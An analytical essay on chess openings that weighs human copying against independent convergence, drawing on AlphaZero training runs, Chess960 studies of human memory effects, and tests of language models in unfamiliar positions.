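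The researchers fitted this model to games from 1980 to 2019 in three openings and got a different result for each. After 1.d4, Black's two main replies are 1...d5 and 1...Nf6. Players chose each reply slightly more often than blind copying predicts when it was rare, and slightly less often when it was common. The difference was at most 1.9 percentage points for 1...d5, and neither winning rates nor elite players seemed to affect the choice. In the Caro-Kann Defence (1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5), White's capture 3.exd5 lost popularity, which Lappo and colleagues link to poor results. In the sharp Najdorf Sicilian, where White has many reasonable sixth moves, the quiet pawn move 6.h3 spread quickly. Its success among the top 50 players predicted its later popularity, which suggests that others followed them.

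I don't think this proves that most opening play is copied. Blind copying is the model's default assumption, but stable shares would also result if players independently formed the same preferences each year. Lappo and colleagues also focused on effects that made sense given chess history, so agreement with that history is weaker support than it looks. The evidence from 3.exd5 and 6.h3 is more informative because those moves' shares changed along with other people's results.

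### When people began to copy engines

Human players now also copy engines. Engines became widely available to elite players in the late 1990s, and Levene and Bar-Ilan mention that players were already using them to prepare openings. Some of the human games in their collection may therefore contain engine ideas, which would also raise the agreement between human and engine moves.

The rise of 6.h3 is probably the best measured example in chess. Lappo and colleagues note that strong engines popularised small pawn moves at the edge of the board, and that top players often have teams who study engine suggestions. An engine idea could therefore reach a few elite players and then everyone who follows their games. But the model did not use engine evaluations as an input, so its results cannot show whether a player copied a grandmaster or checked 6.h3 with an engine at home.

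Professionals now routinely test their opening ideas with engines, according to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025). Its evidence includes 271 hours of commentary on world championship matches and the tournaments that select the challenger, from 2013 to 2024. Such commentary is good evidence that engines have authority among professionals, but we cannot use it to estimate what fraction of these players' opening moves came from engines.

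Go gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison because programs overtook the best players suddenly, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined how early professional games departed from every sequence already on record, within the first 60 moves. New sequences should appear later in games as the record grows. But after superhuman programs arrived, novelty rose sharply on an index that combines these departures. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites this work as evidence that people improved by breaking with traditional strategies.

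Players' novel moves departed from the old human record, but players could have found them by experimenting for themselves. Still, the timing makes it very likely that the programs influenced them, and AlphaGo's unorthodox tactics had caused a sensation among Go players. If the same thing has happened in chess, a new version of the 2006 study might find closer agreement between people and engines because people have learned engine moves. That agreement wouldn't show that engines had come to reason more like people.

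### Why championship games do not help

TCEC's organisers choose its openings, so even its newest games cannot show how engines would open by themselves. The rules set 50 openings for the final, and each engine plays both sides of every one. chess24 reported that engines were already barred from using their own opening books in an earlier season.

The preset lines are a heavily selected sample. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) lists 50 lines for the 2025 final, averaging about eight moves each. The organiser, Jeroen Noomen, took them from the games of famous grandmasters and from a collection called Unbalanced Human Openings. He chose lines that give one side an advantage of about a pawn, which puts it close to winning, because balanced openings produce too many draws. He also preferred positions where Stockfish and Leela disagreed about how to continue. TCEC acknowledges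 that few engines would reach most of its openings on their own.

The practice continued in the next season, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish won the final 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists two games from that match in which the engines took turns playing White in the same Robatsch Defence, and White won both.

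The moves just after a preset line ends are more useful, since an engine without a book has to find them itself. But they come from positions the organiser picked for being lopsided and contentious, where engines are likely to agree with people less often than usual.

### How to tell copying from choosing

The simplest test is to give an engine the 26 positions from the 2006 study without its opening book, then compare the moves it calculates with those of people. A sharp fall in agreement would support the common-source explanation.

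A test that removes an engine's opening book must also exclude any statistics from human games. In the second game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue played without its hand-made book because of a configuration error. It still followed opening theory until move 13, using its extended book of statistics from human games. An observer who knew only that the hand-made book was missing could easily have concluded that Deep Blue had worked out those moves itself.

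Dates provide a second test, because a copy cannot come before the original. Tournament databases show when people first played a move and when it became common, and researchers can still run many old engines on the same position. If a 2005 engine without an opening book preferred 6.h3 in the Najdorf, people who took up the move years later might have learned it from engines. If engines with human opening books played a move only after it became fashionable among grandmasters, and engines without books did not play it, the engines with books probably copied it. A move that people and engines each found before either could have copied it from the other would be much better evidence of independent choice.

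Go researchers have used dates in a similar way. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compares 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020, from before AlphaGo to well after it. It measures the gap in quality between the players' moves and an AI program's. It also uses the different release dates of two programs, which gave players different material to learn from. If the gap narrows after a release, players have probably learned something from the program. They may not have copied its moves, though, since a different move that is just as good would also close the gap.

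Neither test removes the human advice built into an old engine's evaluation function. A 2005 engine that chose 1.e4 without an opening book might have done so because a grandmaster had told its programmer to value the centre. Ruling that out requires a program that learned without human games or hand-written chess advice, as AlphaZero did.

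## What does a machine play when it has seen no human games?

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no games to study, no opening book and no advice about what makes a position good. It still plays many of the openings that people play, including 1.e4 and 1.d4, so copying can't explain all of the agreement between people and machines. But separate training runs of AlphaZero produced sharply different choices in one well-known position, so comparing people with a single run can be misleading.

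### How AlphaZero found its openings

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program played millions of games against itself and finished its chess training in about nine hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six. Its strength matters because convergence can explain agreement only between players good enough to find the good moves.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained the program again and saved copies of the network along the way to see how its openings developed. Each run lasted a million training steps, and each step adjusted the network using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. After every 1,000 steps, the newest network took over playing those games.

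For about the first 25,000 steps, the policy for White's first move stayed close to uniform, with roughly 5% on each of the 20 legal moves. Then 1.e4 and 1.d4 rose quickly, and both were established within about 30,000 more steps. Black's replies to 1.e4 changed just as quickly. The combined share of four standard replies, 1...e5, 1...c5 (the Sicilian), 1...c6 (the Caro-Kann) and 1...e6 (the French), rose from 20%, as in a uniform policy, to 80%. After 1.e4 e5, the network briefly favoured both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then settled on 2.Nf3, the standard human move.

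These changes came soon after the network had learned roughly what the pieces are worth. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this order is not a coincidence, because a better first move brings little benefit to a player who soon gives away a rook. The figure of 25,000 steps depends on the training settings, so it does not measure how hard the openings are to discover. They would have appeared at a different point if the newest network had taken over more or less often.

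*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) provided earlier evidence of the same kind. It took the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database and showed that AlphaZero had played all of them frequently during training. This comparison started from the human list, and the charts of opening sequences in McGrath and colleagues' appendix leave out any move that no human had ever played. Neither would therefore reveal an opening that AlphaZero often played and people had never tried.

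### Two histories in opposite directions

People and AlphaZero reached their present first moves from opposite starting points. McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which shows how widely choices are spread. If p is the share of games that begin with a given move, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A player who always makes the same first move has an entropy of 0. An even split between two moves gives 1 bit, and an even split between four gives 2 bits. If 90% of games begin with one move and 10% with another, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same entropy.

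| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| Human games in the 2006 study | 1.81 | 3.5 |
| Engine games in the 2006 study | 1.81 | 3.5 |
| AlphaZero's policy before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero's policy after training (three runs) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |

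The two figures for the 2006 study follow from Levene and Bar-Ilan's table of the ten most common first moves in each collection. The others come from McGrath and colleagues, who took their human games from a ChessBase database. Early human players nearly always opened with 1.e4, and later generations added 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. AlphaZero began with every legal move and gradually discarded most.

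The earliest human figure is fragile because the database has only 135 games from before 1800, the oldest from 1475. The entropy would be 0.33 bits if 94% of those games began with one move and 6%, or about eight games, began with another. A few more surviving games with 1.d4 could have changed the figure noticeably.

The opposite directions are also less surprising given where each began. AlphaZero started with twenty equally likely first moves, which is the highest entropy possible, so its entropy could only fall as it learned. Early human players were already close to the minimum, so their entropy had little room to fall.

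Human players and AlphaZero also changed their openings for different reasons. Some of the human changes had as much to do with taste as with results. Lappo and colleagues recount that eighteenth-century players valued winning with style and could regard it as ungentlemanly to decline a gambit, an offer of material for an attack. They rarely opened with the queen's pawn, but in the 1927 world championship almost every game began with the Queen's Gambit Declined. From 1971 to 2019, the share of games beginning with each first move hardly changed. AlphaZero learns by playing itself, without regard for manners or reputation, so when it drops a move, the reason must lie in its games, its search or chance.

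### Why AlphaZero's entropy is hard to compare

AlphaZero's final entropy is slightly higher than that of human games, but this does not show that AlphaZero would play a wider range of first moves. The human figures count moves that people played, while AlphaZero's describe its policy, which guides the search and still reflects some of the randomness deliberately added during training.

During training, the program mixes random noise into the policy so that the search tries neglected moves. It also picks the first 30 single moves of each game at random, with better odds for moves that the search explored more. The network learns from those searches, so even poor first moves keep some probability.

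A moderate amount of noise could account for the whole difference. If players chose their first moves as people did in the 2006 table, but picked at random from all 20 possible moves in one game out of five, their entropy would rise from 1.81 to 2.78 bits, which is within AlphaZero's range. AlphaZero's noise works differently, so this calculation does not show how much of its entropy comes from noise.

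Outside training, AlphaZero varies very little. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes it as approximately deterministic when it has the same amount of search, and the researchers had to add randomness to get varied games. Leela, which learned in a similar way, opened with 1.e4 in all 50 of its White games in a match without opening books in early 2019, so the entropy of its first moves was zero. A self-taught program can therefore look more varied or much less varied than people, depending on whether researchers measure its policy or its games.

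Entropy also doesn't measure which moves a player chooses. In Tomašev and colleagues' run on ordinary chess, AlphaZero's policy gave 38% to 1.d4, close to the move's 36% share of human games in the 2006 study, but 1.d4 was AlphaZero's first choice and people's second. The policy also gave a total of 13% to 1.d3, 1.e3, 1.c3 and 1.h3, which began fewer than 0.2% of the human games. Some of that 13% is probably noise, but some may be there because these quiet moves reduce White's chances very little, and people may avoid them mainly because they hope for more from the first move.

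### Four runs and two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. Another is 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which attacks White's pawn on e4. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. After a million steps, the runs had these policies:

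| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly preferred the Berlin and two strongly preferred 3...a6. If each run drew a move from its policy, runs 2 and 3 would choose the same move about 83% of the time and runs 1 and 4 about 77%, while any other pair would do so 7 to 11% of the time. A person who always plays 3...a6 would therefore seem to agree closely with AlphaZero if a researcher had trained only run 1, but hardly at all if the researcher had trained only run 2.

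McGrath and colleagues are not surprised by the split, since according to chess theory there is no major difference in quality between the two moves. The training method may explain why each run still came to prefer one move so strongly. The search favours moves that already have a high probability, and training reinforces the moves the search explored most, so a small early lead can grow as long as the favoured move doesn't lose games. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation.

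Human opinion changed in a similar way. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black than 3...a6, but it became fashionable after Kramnik used it to beat Kasparov in the 2000 world championship match. Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper with Tomašev, recalls in it that 1990s engines put White about a pawn ahead in the endgame that the Berlin often leads to. He trusted "instinct and the human assessment" instead, and modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal.

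The Berlin is therefore a good example of a move that people and a machine found independently. Grandmasters adopted it against the recommendations of the engines they had, and AlphaZero arrived at it without seeing any grandmaster games, so copying cannot explain the match. But two of the four runs preferred 3...a6, so the agreement depended partly on the random seed.

The split also means that disagreement is poor evidence of different reasoning. If two runs of one program can give opposite answers, a person and a program could also choose differently while judging the position in much the same way. But although the runs share a learning method and a search, their networks ended up with different weights and might give weight to different features of the position. Tests on two of the networks did find similar chess concepts in both. ChessBase, in an article about the research, concludes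 more modestly that there is no "unique" good chess player.

### What happens when the rules change

If players converge on the same openings because of the rules of chess, then changing the rules should change the openings, especially when the new rule matters early in the game. Tomašev and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess. They wanted to find variants that people might enjoy, but their results also bear directly on convergence.

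In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares on any move, not just their first. AlphaZero's policy gave 66% to 1.d4 in this variant, compared with 38% in ordinary chess. Another variant allows pawns to move only one square at a time, which makes 1.e4 and 1.d4 illegal. There the policy gave a combined 60% to 1.d3, 1.e3, 1.c3 and 1.h3. An even spread over the 12 legal first moves would have given those four only 33%.

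A more revealing test was to ban castling, the special move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. In ordinary chess, this run of AlphaZero strongly preferred to answer 1.e4 with 1...e5 and then the Berlin, where White's main reply is to castle. Without castling, that reply is impossible, and AlphaZero no longer had such a strong preference for any one defence. Tomašev and colleagues measured the variety of the next 20 moves after 1.e4, counting each side's moves separately. It was equivalent to an even choice among 20 billion sequences in ordinary chess and 810 billion without castling. So AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin depended on the castling rule, as convergence predicts.

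They also measured how far each variant's opening policy diverged from the policy for ordinary chess over the first 20 single moves, with zero meaning the two were identical. The divergence was 20.3 when pawns could move only one square and 13.2 without castling. It was only 2.5 when stalemate counted as a win for the side that forced it, a change that mostly matters in endgames.

The stalemate variant is a useful control because AlphaZero learned it in a separate run. Retraining alone seems to change the openings much less than a rule that affects them directly. Several runs of each variant would have been a better control, because the four runs differed so much on the Ruy Lopez.

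The same study gives a rough estimate of how far good play narrows the choice. Picking legal moves at random would produce the equivalent of about 1.6 × 10^28 equally likely sequences for the first 20 single moves. AlphaZero's policy reduces this to about 2.6 trillion, an average of about four plausible moves per turn instead of 26. Two players who each chose at random from the same four moves would agree a quarter of the time, even if they had nothing else in common. The real figure could be higher or lower, since the policy contains noise and some positions have only one good move.

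In Connect Four, convergence can explain nearly everything. The first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column, so two perfect players will choose the same first move. Starting in the centre is an advantage even in poor play. When Flick and colleagues made a weak program play itself, the first player won 63% of games after starting in the centre and between 32% and 45% after starting in the other columns.

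Good first moves in chess differ much less in strength. Flick and colleagues ran simulations that assumed modest differences between ten openings, and needed about 5,000 games per opening to have an 80% chance of identifying the best one. The rules of Connect Four are enough to explain why two players both start in the centre, but when two chess players both prefer 1.e4 to 1.d4, the rules of chess explain only why each chose a good move, not why they chose the same one.

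### Do other self-taught programs make the same choices?

*Diversifying AI* (2023) reports on a group of AlphaZero players trained to differ from one another. In eight popular opening positions the players chose different moves, all of which grandmasters had played at the highest level, though some only rarely. This fits the idea that the rules determine which moves are good and leave the choice among them open. But using popular positions makes this overlap more likely, since grandmasters have had plenty of time to try every reasonable move in them.

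The evidence about Leela is weaker because it comes from forum posts. In *Graphs of evolution of Leela's openings* (2018), Morten Lohne remarked that AlphaZero never really favored the Sicilian during training, while Leela had played it for a long time. McGrath and colleagues' combined figure of 80% for four replies to 1.e4 would not show this difference, because the Sicilian is one of the four. According to drmrboss, in *Opening Choice by Leela*, a later Leela run ranked 1.d4 first, 1.Nf3 second and 1.e4 third, and answered 1.e4 with the Berlin. The Leela that played the 2019 match always opened with 1.e4. If the posts are accurate, Leela's runs differ from one another much as AlphaZero's do, and they differ even on the first move.

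AlphaZero also learned shogi, or Japanese chess, where it departed from human convention more clearly than in chess. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest shogi players, is quoted in Silver and colleagues' 2018 account as saying that some of its moves go against shogi theory. He gave the example of its king moving to the centre of the board, where it looks exposed, while AlphaZero stays in control of the game. A program that learns without human games will not always settle on the moves people prefer. The program and people will agree only if both have found the good moves, and human theory may have wrongly rejected some of them. It may also be that a central king works only for a player who can defend it as accurately as AlphaZero.

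### Convergence or a shared heuristic?

AlphaZero could not have copied human games, so convergence explains its broad agreement with people well. Both open with 1.e4 or 1.d4 rather than 1.f3 because 1.f3 is worse, and a strong player will eventually notice. Convergence explains finer agreement much less well. Nothing in AlphaZero's training suggests that the rules of chess favour the particular share of games that both people and engines opened with 1.e4 in the 2006 study, so copying remains the better explanation for that match.

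It is harder to tell whether AlphaZero and people also share a heuristic. Their searches clearly differ in scale. Silver and colleagues estimate that a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a traditional engine tens of millions. All three can choose 1.e4, so the move does not depend on one particular way of searching.

AlphaZero's policy favours 1.e4 before any search begins. In that respect it is more like a master who recognises a position and knows what to play than like Deep Blue. Self-play could have taught the network something like "control the centre" because it wins games, which is also why people learned it. The rules of chess would then have led people and the network to the same heuristic as well as the same move. But in a well-known position, an observer could not tell from the move alone whether a player had used that heuristic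 or reached the move another way.

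## What happens when the opening is unfamiliar?

Unfamiliar positions can reveal differences between methods that choose the same move in familiar ones. In the ordinary starting position, habit, an opening book and a long calculation can all lead to 1.e4. If someone shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, a player who follows habit still opens with 1.e4, the book has no entry, and an engine has to calculate from the new position and may choose a different move.

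Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer invented in 1996, gives players unfamiliar starting positions. A random draw sets the order of White's back-row pieces, and Black's pieces mirror them. The king must be between the rooks, and the bishops must be on squares of opposite colours. There are 960 possible arrangements, including the one used in ordinary chess. Players already know how the pieces move, but their memorised openings rarely apply. Even elite players have to think deeply about the first few moves, according to The Spectator's *good keymer*.

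### People keep playing the moves they know

*The Memory Premium* (Salant, Spenkuch and Almog, 2025) studied the first moves of 147,357 people playing Chess960 for the first time on Lichess, a popular chess website. All of them had White in a rated game and had already made at least 20 first moves in ordinary chess on the site. Half had played more than 276 ordinary games there, and the average rating was 1,555, but 61% lost their first Chess960 game.

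The researchers knew which first moves each player had made in earlier ordinary games, an average of 4.5 different moves per player. In Chess960, players were 12.1 percentage points more likely to choose a move they had used before than one they had not. But this raw difference is misleading, because the moves most people have used, such as 1.e4, are also popular for good reasons.

Chess960 makes it possible to separate a move's familiarity from its quality, since a move that is good in one starting position can be bad in another. Salant and colleagues had Stockfish score every possible first move in all 960 positions. A move's score in ordinary chess explained less than 6% of the variation in its Chess960 scores. They then estimated this equation:

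chance of choosing a move = δ × used before + γ × quality + usual popularity of the move

"Used before" is 1 if the player had made the move in ordinary chess and 0 otherwise, and quality is Stockfish's score. The last term is a separate constant for each move, so the equation compares people who had used 1.e4 with people who had not, rather than comparing 1.e4 with 1.a3. Salant and colleagues call δ the memory premium. It is how much more often people choose a move because they have used it, if the equation has accounted for everything else.

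Players were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose a move they had used before. This premium rose to 4.5 points when the comparison was limited to the same move in the same starting position, among players who had used the same number of other moves. A typical position has about 20 legal first moves, so the average move has a 5% chance of being chosen, and the premium is 75 to 89% of that. If past use were the only difference between moves, an unused move would have about a 4% chance of being chosen and a used one about 8.5%.

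Move quality mattered less. Moves near the top of the quality range were about a pawn better than those near the bottom, but players chose them only about 3.2 percentage points more often. This weak preference is understandable, because a first move that is 30 centipawns better raises White's chance of winning by only about one percentage point.

The premium was about the same for players above and below the median rating, but it was twice as large for people who had played relatively few ordinary games. It also shrank with practice. Among 16,731 people who played at least 50 games of Chess960 as White, it levelled off at about 2.5 points after about 25 games.

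### Memory or taste?

A player who likes to bring out a knight early might choose 1.Nf3 in both kinds of chess without recalling any earlier game. The main comparison is between different people, so it cannot fully rule out such differences in taste.

Salant and colleagues therefore looked at 41,990 cases in which someone first used a move in ordinary chess after starting to play Chess960. The move's share of that person's Chess960 games rose immediately by about 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the main estimate, and a second method gave similar results. However, using a move once is a weak reminder, and players had used the familiar moves in the main analysis more than 100 times on average. When the researchers applied their main method to moves that players had used only once, at a similar stage of their Chess960 experience, the premium was 0.43 points.

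That close match supports the main method, but only for moves that players had barely used. Taste could still explain part of the larger premium for a move someone has chosen a hundred times. It could also explain part of the 0.3 points, if players take up a move in both games because they have recently started to like it.

The premium changes in the same ways as recall, which is better evidence for memory. People remember things more easily if they have met them often, recently and in similar surroundings, and less easily if newer memories interfere. The premium was larger for moves that players had used often or recently. It also grew by 0.28 points for each piece that stood on its ordinary square.

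To test for interference, Salant and colleagues looked at each player's second game of Chess960. The premium was 3.9 points if the player had played ordinary chess since the first game, and 2.7 if not. It was also smaller if the first game had begun from a very strange position. Because Lichess assigns positions at random, differences in taste cannot easily explain this last result. But players might have learned from a strange first game to examine the board more carefully, which would also reduce the premium.

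Salant and colleagues link the premium to the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Salant and colleagues extend the idea from judgments to choices by proposing that players are more likely to choose a move that comes to mind easily.

Memory could have this effect in several ways. People might overrate familiar moves, feel more certain about them, consider few others, or stop at the first move that seems good enough. In a revised version of the paper, Salant and colleagues add a laboratory experiment that supports the third possibility, in which people use memory to choose which options to consider carefully. This resembles the first step of "take the first", but people could still compare those options before choosing.

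They also argue that the habit may be boundedly rational, meaning sensible for someone with limited time and attention. Choosing at random among used moves gives better results on average than choosing at random among all legal moves. Someone who found the best used move would lose very little by ignoring the rest, unless the position was very unlike ordinary chess. In practice, people did better with used moves except in the most unfamiliar positions, which fits this argument.

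### What engines do in the same positions

Without its opening book, a search engine has no stored first moves to draw on, so it runs the same search from all 960 starting positions. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, had Stockfish evaluate each position at a search depth of 30, roughly the number of single moves the engine looks ahead. White was better in 959 positions, by 0.33 pawns on average. The standard starting position scored 0.28, close to the middle of the range.

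Stockfish made large mistakes when it searched less deeply. At depth 10, it put White nearly six pawns ahead in one starting position. At depth 15, its highest score was about 1.2 pawns, and at depth 30 it was 0.81. None of the three positions it rated best for White at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20. People in the Chess960 study favoured moves they had used before, whereas a shallow search goes wrong because the engine stops before it finds an important reply. Past experience could also affect Stockfish through the neural network that scores its positions, but Barthelemy did not test this.

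Barthelemy also measured how clearly the best move stands out. If Δ is the difference in centipawns between the best and second-best moves, the information needed to identify the best one is:

information in bits = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

Two equally good moves give 1 bit, a gap of 10 centipawns between them gives 0.45 bits, and a gap of 50 gives about 0.01. Barthelemy added up these values over the first ten moves by each side, following the engine's preferred line, so the maximum total is 20 bits. Totals for the 960 positions ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits. Ordinary chess had 11.2, higher than about 72% of the others.

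Barthelemy treats this total as a measure of difficulty, and online players tend to think longer when it is high. But when two moves are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a player chooses. The total may be a better guide to how much agreement convergence can explain. At 2.6 bits, one move stands out on most turns, so strong players should agree whatever their methods. At 17.2 bits, the top two moves are nearly equal on most turns, so close agreement would need another explanation, such as copying or a shared preference. Ordinary chess is towards the upper end, which fits the earlier finding that its rules leave the choice between 1.e4 and 1.d4 open.

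A familiar appearance does not make the best move more obvious. The 17.2-bit position differs from the standard setup only in that the knights and bishops have swapped places. The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain, because Barthelemy calculated these totals at depth 15 and followed only one line of play from each position.

Chess960 may widen the gap between people and engines. In *Chess960 Superhumans!*, a commentator on the engine championship felt that engines were even further ahead of people than in ordinary chess. In one game, the commentator doubted that they could have thought of any of Black's opening moves. This is only an impression, but people do lose the benefit of years of opening study in Chess960, while an engine loses only its database of opening moves.

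Self-taught programs are harder to predict. The policy of a network trained only on ordinary chess could still favor 1.e4 in Chess960, and the search would then have to correct that bias. Superhuman Go programs have lost to unusual strategies that people handle easily.

### Language models in familiar and random positions

General language models have read a great deal about common openings and almost nothing about most other positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested them on 1,500 positions of three kinds:

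- 500 well-known positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
- 500 near-familiar positions, which the researchers made by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the ordinary start, and which did not appear in the database
- 500 random positions, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board.

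The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish then measured the centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsened the position. The best move has a loss of zero. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that same value.

The oldest model was GPT-3.5, from March 2023, followed by GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much reasoning text it generates before answering. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, only at their lowest reasoning settings.

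| Model | Illegal moves, well-known | Near-familiar | Random | Average loss, well-known | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
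| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows use one and the last two rows the other, so small differences between them mean little.)

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Illegal moves account for much, but not all, of the decline. In the random positions, even the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than randomly chosen legal moves.

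Part of the increase in loss probably comes from the positions themselves. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela, with two seconds per position. It made no illegal moves, and its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets. These figures are very likely for the well-known and random sets, in which case Leela's loss grew about 14-fold, compared with about 15-fold for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Leela played far better throughout, but its loss grew by a similar ratio, so a large relative decline is poor evidence that a model relies on memorised text. Leela also had little experience of random positions, so the comparison does not show whether they are harder or just less familiar.

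Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move against them is a limited task. But the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the well-known ones. A player in check must end the threat to the king, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions with a check and in fewer than 1% of those without one. Its errors in random positions were therefore largely failures to detect a check or respond to it legally. Even without a check, the other models made more illegal moves in random positions than in near-familiar ones.

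Claude's figure of 72% illegal moves in random positions needs a separate caution because the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, and 200 of its 500 answers reached the limit. Without those answers, 54% of its moves were illegal.

The study has no human comparison. Pleiss and colleagues expect that people in strange positions would become slower but not break the rules more often. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on a board with unfamiliar symbols and made errors less than 1% of the time. But looking for a check is much easier than choosing a good move on a scrambled board. The Chess960 games cannot show whether people would break the rules more often, because Lichess does not accept illegal moves.

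More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in well-known positions, 85% in near-familiar ones and 65% in random ones. It used about 3,400 tokens per well-known position and 17,000 per random one, so the relative gain per token was much smaller in random positions. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong, because the largest relative gain came in near-familiar positions, which were missing from the database and where illegal moves fell from 21% to none. Hard positions would also require more calculation from a player who remembered nothing.

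### How later models play

These results are weak evidence of how well language models played by late 2026, especially with more time to reason. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) includes two leading general models, listed as Sol and Gemini, at high reasoning effort. The paper's own chess model, Queen, was rated 2,697 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. Queen's reported expected scores against the other two imply ratings of about 2,070 for Sol and 2,200 for Gemini. Each model played only 32 games, so these ratings are rough, but they are far above the average of 1,555 in the Chess960 study.

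Queen is a language model with part of an engine inside it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports that a network from Leela reads the board and a small language model turns the result into a move and an explanation. Without that network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Because Queen and Leela both use the network, their choices have a common source when they pick the same move. *CHSM8* (2026) measured Queen's rating at 2,354 over 200 games and found that 6 to 11% of its answers were missing or illegal.

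Ratings from whole games do not show how well a model handles unfamiliar positions, since ordinary games start from familiar ones. *Game Arena* (2026) tested ten leading models available in February 2026 and found that weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on. All ten favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a test with varied openings. Reliance on familiar text would produce both the increase in illegal moves and the preference for the Sicilian, but the Sicilian is also a good defence, and errors can build up over a long game for other reasons.

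No one seems to have repeated the familiarity test on late-2026 models at high reasoning effort. These models would probably make far fewer illegal moves, since even moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's illegal-move rate in random positions from 65% to 12%. Their moves could still be weaker in random positions than in well-known ones, as even Leela's probably were.

### The same heuristic or the same symptom?

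The two studies do not establish that people and language models behave alike when a position is new, let alone that both fall back on memory, because they measured different things. Salant and colleagues examined which of several equally good moves people chose, while Pleiss and colleagues examined whether the models' moves were good and legal. A model could play very badly in random positions without favouring familiar moves at all.

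Researchers could look for a memory premium in language models by asking them for first moves in all 960 starting positions and using Stockfish to control for quality. Every copy of a model has had the same training, so they couldn't repeat the human study exactly, but they could train several copies further on different collections of ordinary games. One collection might include many games with 1.b3 and another none. If the copy trained on the first collection chose 1.b3 more often in Chess960, even where that move was no better than others, that copy would have a memory premium. This test would be cleaner than the human one because the researchers would choose each copy's extra training games, so differences in taste could not explain the result.

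Such a premium would still not show that people and models use the same heuristic, because almost any program that learns from examples will favour moves that were common in them, especially in similar positions. Recency and interference are more informative. A person's premium fades over time, but a model's will not if its weights stay fixed. Researchers could imitate interference by giving a model some ordinary games between two Chess960 positions, then checking whether its premium grows as people's did.

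The most useful test would target the step at which memory affects the choice. The laboratory experiment by Salant and colleagues suggests that people use memory to decide which moves to consider. Researchers could ask people and models to assess every legal first move before choosing one. If that removed most of the premium in both, memory had probably been narrowing the options in both, so people and models would share that part of the procedure. If it removed the premium only in people, the models must favour familiar moves for some other reason.

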